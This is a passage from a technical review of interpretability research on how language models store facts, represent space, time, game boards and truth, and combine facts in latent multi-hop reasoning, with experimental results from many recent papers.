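Even the finished state is often not enough. When the researchers used it in all the higher layers but used Gates's states in the lower ones, Llama failed on 44.5 percent of prompts and Qwen on 56 percent. When processing later words in the prompt, the model apparently also uses the subject's states from earlier layers of the path.

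Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across many layers and with a lot of redundancy. They think their greedy search misses many working paths, so the true redundancy may be greater. But they also say that a model may not use the second paths on a normal run, and that these paths could be useless remnants of training. The results also depend on what the skipped layers receive. When they received a copy of the path's latest state instead of Gates's states, the second paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9.

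A long path also doesn't prove that the attribute is spread over several layers, since some layers may only prepare the subject's state for the one that supplies "German", or convert the result into a form that later layers can read. The second path is better evidence, but the two paths need not be entirely separate and may share the layer that matters most. Meng and colleagues had already proposed that several middle layers each contribute some of a subject's properties, so the new results count more against the simpler view that each fact sits in one layer. They may also help explain why the best layers for editing a fact are often not those that causal tracing identifies, since an edit could work at any necessary step.

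### The same fact in different question formats

A database that contains the capital of France should give the same answer to an open question and a multiple-choice question, because both look up the same entry. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether language models work this way, using 230 facts and six formats: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer, choosing the wrong answer, and judging whether a statement is true.

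They first followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 saved stages of training. If all formats draw on one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle:

E(f,t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

E(f,t) is the first stage at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t. E(f, other) is the first stage at which it reliably retrieves f in any other format, and E(t) is the first at which it can handle format t for at least a quarter of the facts. For example, if the model can name the capital of France from stage 20 and handle multiple-choice questions from stage 30, it should correctly answer a multiple-choice question about that capital by stage 30.

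The prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test it, and for 50.3 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model. Some of these failures may have simpler causes than separate storage. Recognising "Paris" among four options takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts learned in formats that involve choosing or judging answers were available in other formats on time in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, excluding true-or-false questions as the target. For facts learned in formats that require producing answers, the range was 40 to 90 percent. Some failures may also occur because the model is still bad at a format when it can handle only a quarter of the facts in it.

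Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each pair of fact and format in four other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained a mask that selects attention heads and MLP neurons. Training minimised the sum of four penalties:

- Necessity: removing the selected components should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance.
- Sufficiency: when a placeholder replaces "France" in the prompt, restoring the selected components' original activity should bring the probability of "Paris" back to its normal value.
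- Specificity: neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.
- Sparsity: the mask should select as few components as possible.

In a representative case, which tested facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy in the target format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Restoring the components' activity recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The test prompts used wordings that were absent from the masks' training data.

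These masks show that each format depends partly on components of its own, but not how much the formats share, because the specificity penalty penalizes selecting shared components. Where accuracy fell by only 29 percent, much of the model's recall may depend on components it also uses for other formats. The result still differs from ordinary redundancy, because if a model had several interchangeable copies of a fact, removing one should not lower accuracy in any format.

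Writing out reasoning seems to give a model access to more of these components. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on questions about which country a landmark is in. When they removed a format's own components, accuracy fell by 20 to 72 percent if the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent if it reasoned first. When they instead removed the components of whichever other format did the most damage, accuracy fell by at most 8 percent for direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent for answers with reasoning. This fits the idea that reasoning uses components from several formats, although a longer answer also has more places where the damage could cause an error.

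The format in which a model learns a fact may explain part of the separation. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models new facts either by repeating a statement or by giving varied examples, such as restatements, questions and implications. After repetition, the share of answers that were approximately right was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were strictly right. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. The difference appeared on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with something else.

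### Self-repair and the evidence from ablation

Removing a component may not show whether a fact depends on it, because other components often compensate for the loss, as the backup heads do in the sentences about John and Mary. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts. They replaced an attention layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the score of the model's original answer more than it had before. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

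Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

DE is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds directly to the right token's score. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the models tested, self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

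Some of the recovery after a head is removed happens without any backup component replacing it. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream's vector, so the rescaling before the output matrix amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this alone offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Another part of the recovery comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

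Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation of this kind explains self-repair in general. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength λ. At 1 it has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict:

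E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is the slope. The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they counteract the verdict more as the main signal gets stronger. With invented numbers, if own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 once the signal is gone. This rise can look like a backup switching on, but the component responds to the signal in the same way throughout.

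The researchers selected components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. They also tested the heads from the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. The researchers did not test the recall of an attribute such as "German".

Because of self-repair, a small drop in the answer's score after ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Self-repair can also change which components seem to matter most, although Rushing and Nanda think researchers can usually still identify the important ones, because a few matter far more than the rest. Recovery after ablation is similarly weak evidence that the model stores a second copy of the fact, because rescaling and weaker cancellation can raise the score of an answer that other components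 already support.

The second paths that Hochman and colleagues found are harder to explain this way, because the layers on such a path have to turn Merkel's state into one that leads to "German" while the skipped layers receive information about someone else. Self-repair is also less of a problem for the masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained. The rest of the model could compensate during training and testing, so the drops in accuracy remained despite any repair.

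### What it would take to know a fact

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) proposes a criterion for whether a model knows a fact when its answers to different questions rely on different components. The criterion is based on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which lies between looking up a stored statement (explicit knowledge) and merely behaving as if one knew the fact. Tacit knowledge requires all the answers that depend on the same fact to have a common cause inside the system.

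Suppose a network answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It may have memorised the two sentences separately, or one internal process may produce both answers. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, but they can change the process behind one answer and check whether the other changes too. If both answers come from the same process, the change should affect every answer about the tower's location but not answers about where the Brandenburg Gate is. If the network memorised the sentences separately, the other answer would stay the same.

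Davies also required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs about the same thing share a property that triggers the common cause. He doubted that neural networks could meet this last condition, because their representation of a word changes with its context. Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same process. She cites the edits by Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that language models can have tacit knowledge, because the edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since knowing a capital is often thought to require beliefs and the concept of a capital.

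The edits are weaker evidence than they seem, because they insert a new association. The new answer may carry over to paraphrases because the model uses the edited state of "Eiffel Tower" to answer all of them, even if the old answers had separate causes. Budding notes that the edits are imperfect and that a common cause may extend over several layers. Her criterion therefore doesn't require a fact to be stored in one place. A process spread over six layers would meet it if all the relevant answers depended on that process.

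The criterion depends on which questions one expects to have a common cause. The masks worked on new wordings within a format, which suggests a common cause there, but across formats the common cause is at best partial. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) examined a narrower kind of storage, in a fixed set of knowledge neurons. It found that many facts have no such set, even across different ways of asking for the same fact, and proposed that the neurons depend on the query, with attention helping to select them. A more direct test of tacit knowledge would be to look for components whose removal eliminates one fact in every format but spares all other facts. Elhelo and colleagues trained their masks to avoid such components.

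### The best reply from defenders of localized storage

Defenders of localized storage can give up the idea of one layer per fact and still hold that storage is concentrated. Garcia and colleagues describe MLP layers in general as a place where facts are stored. Hochman and colleagues find that the attribute is ready at an early point, which is also consistent with storage in a limited region, at least for the main path.

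A further reply is that researchers often identify the components that extract a fact for the answer, rather than those that look it up earlier. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes this distinction and argues that common localization methods favour the extraction components because these affect the output most, and that this makes edits less robust. The differences between formats could then arise during extraction, with a fact stored in one place but extracted by different components for each format. The masks covered heads and neurons throughout the model, so they don't rule this out. But removing the selected components left other facts in the same format intact, so the extraction components would have to be specific to each fact as well as each format.

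The most striking evidence for localization comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the name:

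S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here z is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level and spread, so a high score means the neuron responds strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of entities.

Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The researchers found a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. In another test, they replaced the name in each question with "X" and gave X the average state of many entities. They then activated the entity's neuron, or its top few neurons. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3 percent of 109 questions, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated the wrong neuron. In the examples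 they tested, an entity's neuron usually also responded to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages.

The experiment may make the effect look cleaner than it is. A factor of −3 not only removes a neuron's contribution but also pushes the state in the opposite direction. The researchers also chose the strength of activation separately for each entity, which made success more likely. Some neurons may respond partly to a word, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

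An entity cell also corresponds to a person or place rather than a single fact, since suppressing Obama's cell impairs recall of many facts about him. Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as access points to factual circuits distributed across the model. The most defensible claim of localization so far is that, for many well-known entities in at least one model, a single neuron can control access to what the model has learned about them, though the facts themselves need not be stored in one place.

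## Representations of places, times, situations and truth

Most of the facts discussed so far have one-word answers. A city's location, however, also determines how far it is from every other city. A model that represented these distances would have something more like a map than a list of separate facts. Researchers call an internal representation a "world model" if it has the same structure as the thing it represents. They have looked for world models in large language models and in smaller ones trained only on games or journeys, and they disagree about how coherent those world models are.

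### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through Llama 2 models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then looked for the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the hidden state for one place, and the matching row of Y is that place's latitude and longitude. The second term keeps the weights small, so the probe fits less noise. Gurnee and Tegmark trained similar probes for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of dates.

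A good fit would not prove that the model has a map. Suppose it has one feature per country, such as "is in Peru". The probe could give each feature the coordinates of that country's centre, and all the geography would then come from the probe's training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes without any places from one country, state or borough, or without any dates from one period, and tested them on what they had left out. For each name, they counted what share of the names had a predicted position closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the results were:

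| What the probe predicts | R² | Error with the region or period included | Error with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
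| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Probes still predicted dates well when a period was left out of their training data. When a country was left out, they tended to place it in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider only weak evidence for a map. The model might instead have yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders.

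To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in Llama 2 7B has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing its activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted after prompts of the form "Bohemian Rhapsody by Queen was written in 19". Silencing a location neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", but silencing the date neuron mostly harmed predictions of titles rather than dates. These neurons clearly affect the output, but that doesn't show that the model uses the probe's whole direction as a coordinate.

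The names themselves also give a lot away, since many contain a local language or a typical ending. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted locations from nothing but short strings of letters in the names and reached an R² of 0.61 for the world. Garg proposes measuring how much of the remaining range a probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from the text alone, and the ceiling, here set to 1, is the best possible score. For world places in the largest model, U is (0.911 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 0.77. Across the three Llama 2 models, the probes for the world and the United States recovered 63 to 77 percent of the range between floor and ceiling, so they scored well above what the text alone would give. For New York, the published scores run from 0.22 to 0.36 and the floor is 0.33, so borough names and numbers in the place names could explain the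 whole result.

Later work has examined the shape of these representations. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* fits one straight direction per coordinate, while *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data to fit many smooth functions of date or position, and reports a curved timeline and a curved map in Llama 2 7B. The best layer to probe may depend on the task. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes stopped improving about halfway through the model, but *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the most precise locations in later layers. This may be because it studied models tuned to output coordinates, which their last layers would then need to represent.

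Some evidence also suggests that a well-ordered timeline helps a model reason about dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to read the day, month and year of a date, and compared the probes' R² with the models' accuracy on tasks such as date arithmetic and converting time zones. In languages with plenty of training data, a linear encoding of time predicted accuracy better than the way the tokenizer split up dates, and the encoding of the year was typically the most predictive. This is a correlation, so a third factor could improve both the encoding and the accuracy.

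### A board inside a game model

Board games allow a cleaner test, because the researcher knows the true situation after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its training data contained only the names of squares, such as "C5", and not the board or the rules.

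The Othello model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6 percent of squares. Linear probes for color did worse because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's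 turn, and a linear probe can't compute this from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

The interventions are the strongest evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states at the last move until their probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions, counting illegal moves that were predicted and legal moves that were missing. The average was 2.7 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average to 0.10 by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states. The model's predictions even fit altered boards that no legal game can produce.

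However, the model doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that the model uses several methods at once.

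Garg's check also supports the "mine" and "yours" account. A baseline that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all colour changes was right on about 80 percent of squares. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, but the one for "mine" and "yours" did far better, so it must pick up the effect of the colour changes. The result also extends beyond one small model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without using labelled examples.

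### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Checking whether a model makes legal moves in a game is a weak test of whether it has a world model. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because a move is legal unless its column is full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for tests that check more than the next move.

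They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". Two tests then checked whether a model keeps track of where it is:

- Compression: if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two routes reach different intersections or have different destinations, the model should accept the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

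The researchers also forced random detours and checked whether the models still found a valid route.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours at 10 percent of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100 percent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8 percent |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | about 100 percent | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3 percent |
| Random walks | about 100 percent | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 percent |

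A linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time in all three models, so a probe and a count of legal turns would not have revealed the problem. Even the random-walk model failed half of the compression test. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's gave a much better map.

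The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests, while the version trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when forced to depart from its usual moves. In both domains, random training data produced a more coherent model than purposeful data did.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, opened up the random-walk taxi model and came to a different conclusion about it. They averaged the hidden states at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction u per intersection. In the middle of the model, these directions identified the current position correctly at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections. To test whether the model uses them, they "teleported" the taxi from intersection X to intersection T, where a different turn leads to the destination:

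h′ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

The model then chose the right turn for T in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when the researchers used random intersections. It also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that information, the model still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations.

The model failed the tests because it has to represent more than 4,500 intersections, and their directions overlap. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens and interference from the others grows, until the model picks a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct intersection's direction during the route, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on a harsh detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent, but much of the failure remained. The defence applies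 only to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest paths, the same method could reliably identify only 13 and 17 percent of intersections.

The training objective also affects the map a model learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a taxi model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next turn, and the reconstructed map became more consistent with the real one.

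### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. Its force predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each set of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

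In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the board. The models often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models group positions with the same legal next moves instead of representing the board. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, which represents intersections with the same legal turns with similar directions. They see this as useful because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal.

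A reply to the orbit result came from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, who blame the way the original model received its data. It split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated starting vector, so the model had to learn from examples which bins lie next to each other. It never learned this precisely, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the model could see:

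| Positions the model can see | Fit of a linear probe for force (R²) | Fit of a linear probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given two positions represents Newton's forces, while the model given 100 represents the planet's elliptical orbit, as Kepler described it, and predicts more accurately. A model may therefore represent the orbit coherently without representing Newton's law. But these results come from probes on a simplified problem with one planet per orbit, and they do not show that either model could apply what it represents to a new task.

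### Following a changing situation

Language models also have to follow situations that exist only in the text. After "Ann puts the key in the drawer. Ben moves it to the box", the model has to work out that the key is now in the box. A decoder can't revise the hidden states of the first sentence, so it has to represent the new location in the hidden states of later words.

Gurnee and Tegmark point to an early study of this problem, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which found that a linear readout can recover an object's current properties and relations at different points in a text. Editing the representations also changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the positions of objects in hidden states and concluded that models form linear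 representations of space. It also examined whether "above" and "below" correspond to opposite directions in those states.

Behavioural tests suggest that models don't track such situations reliably. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models statements about where three people are sitting, such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 was right every time when the statements determined the whole seating plan. But when two different sets of statements left the same seating plans possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were allowed. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21, and the best model's was 0.53. These models are now old, and the test doesn't show whether they failed to represent the situation or failed to use their representation. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and colleagues in which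 models formed a representation from the prompt but sometimes didn't use it when the task required it.

Researchers can also easily overestimate what a probe finds in a conversation. Earlier researchers had used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and income level from the hidden states of a Llama 2 chat model with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. Garg got 92 to 98 percent from the words of the conversations alone, because the simulated users revealed these traits by design.

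### Truth directions

A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Australia" may represent that the statement is false, as well as the two places. To test for this, researchers train a linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states, usually those at the final full stop. The probe's weights form the truth direction. This direction could instead track something that merely correlates with truth in the training set, so the probe must also work on new topics and sentence forms.

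Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured how often a probe gives a true statement a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. On the original type of statement, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they almost always scored the false statement higher. One explanation is that these layers represent whether the city and country belong together. Paris and France do, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false.

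In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types. Poulis and colleagues separated a direction that flips under negation from one that doesn't. At layer 7, the first explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the second about 10 percent. At layer 12 they were equal, and in later layers the second explained more. This helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about negation, since many had tested only one layer. The choice of model may be another reason. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) investigated this by repeating the negation test on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

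The best evidence for a general truth direction comes from transfer between very different topics. Marks and Tegmark published an influential set of tests of this transfer in 2023, and Garg compared them with predictions from the wording alone. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers correctly classified 97 percent of statements about Spanish-English translations as true or false, while predictions from the wording alone were right for 49 percent. Probes trained on statements about cities, with and without negation, correctly classified 96 to 99 percent of negated statements about translations, while predictions from the wording were again no better than chance.

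Truth directions generalise less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse on arithmetic with two or three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge the harder statements, so the truth direction may be missing for those statements because the model doesn't know the answer.

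The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. It also made directions learned from arithmetic work better on factual statements. The study tested four models from 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current models.

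To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers add it to the hidden states of a false statement and check whether the model now treats the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark reported that this worked, and that subtracting the direction made the model treat true statements as false. This fits the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, in which one or two neurons strongly influenced such judgments. In both cases, the model was judging a statement. Attempts to steer models towards truthful answers depend on the model using the same direction when it writes an ordinary answer, which these results don't show.

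### Knowing whether it knows

A model can also represent whether it has any facts to recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Changing these features influences whether a chat model refuses to answer, even though the researchers trained the autoencoders on the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The features also disrupt the last stage in the standard account of factual recall, in which attention heads carry an entity's attributes to the final token.

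*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says that it doesn't know when asked about an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names in a question about an invented name, the model made up an answer. This suggests that some hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't know the particular fact.

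The opposite also happens, when a model has the right answer in its hidden states but gives a wrong one. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues could often recover England's real capital after a prompt had repeated a false one. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures this hidden knowledge more generally. For each question, it takes pairs of a correct and a wrong answer and defines knowledge as

K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

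K measures what the model expresses when the score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the answers, and what the model encodes when the score comes from a probe on the hidden states. K was consistently higher with the probe, by an amount that varied between models. In an extreme case, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model was very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

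However, ranking supplied answers takes less knowledge than producing one, as with multiple-choice questions. The probe is also trained on labelled answers, whereas the model's own probabilities are used without such training. A model with hidden knowledge in this sense may therefore be unable to find the answer by itself.

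## Combining two or more facts without writing out the steps

"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two facts to complete: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the first fact and then use it to find the second. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model has to answer immediately, so any intermediate step has to happen in its hidden states. If each relation r is a function that takes one entity to another, a question with k hops has the form

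eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1

Here e₀ is the subject, eₖ is the answer, and the entities in between are bridge entities. In the example, r₀ maps Dallas to its state, Texas, and r₁ maps Texas to its capital, Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, and it does not appear in the prompt.

A correct answer does not show that the model first identified Texas. Dallas and Austin are large cities in the same state and often appear in the same texts, so the model might associate them directly.

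### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an attribution graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. They grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features, while the features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and this group then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from the Dallas features directly to the features that promote "Austin".

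An attribution graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the path in the model itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model output something other than a capital.

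The researchers then replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they ran the Dallas prompt again, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so the second step must be able to use whichever state the model represents. Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed stronger activation.

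The swap does not show how much the normal answer depends on the Texas step and how much on the shortcut. It also can't show how common such paths are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### How often models recall and use the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three Llama 2 models for each of the two steps separately, using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 combinations of relations. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the first step is to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity), and the second is to recall his mother.

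The test for the first hop used the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to measure the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It checked whether this was higher than in a prompt that describes someone else. The comparison prompt changed either the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the model's answer closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity of the two answers as

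C = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the next word after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is large when two distributions differ. They nudged the hidden state x in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge entity, R(x):

x′ = x + α ∇R(x)

If C rises as α increases from zero, the second hop counts as a success. Both tests have a chance level of 50 percent. At the best layer for each test, the success rates were:

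| Model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71 percent | 63 percent | 64 percent |
| Llama 2 13B | 72 percent | 64 percent | 65 percent |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 percent | 76 percent | 61 percent |

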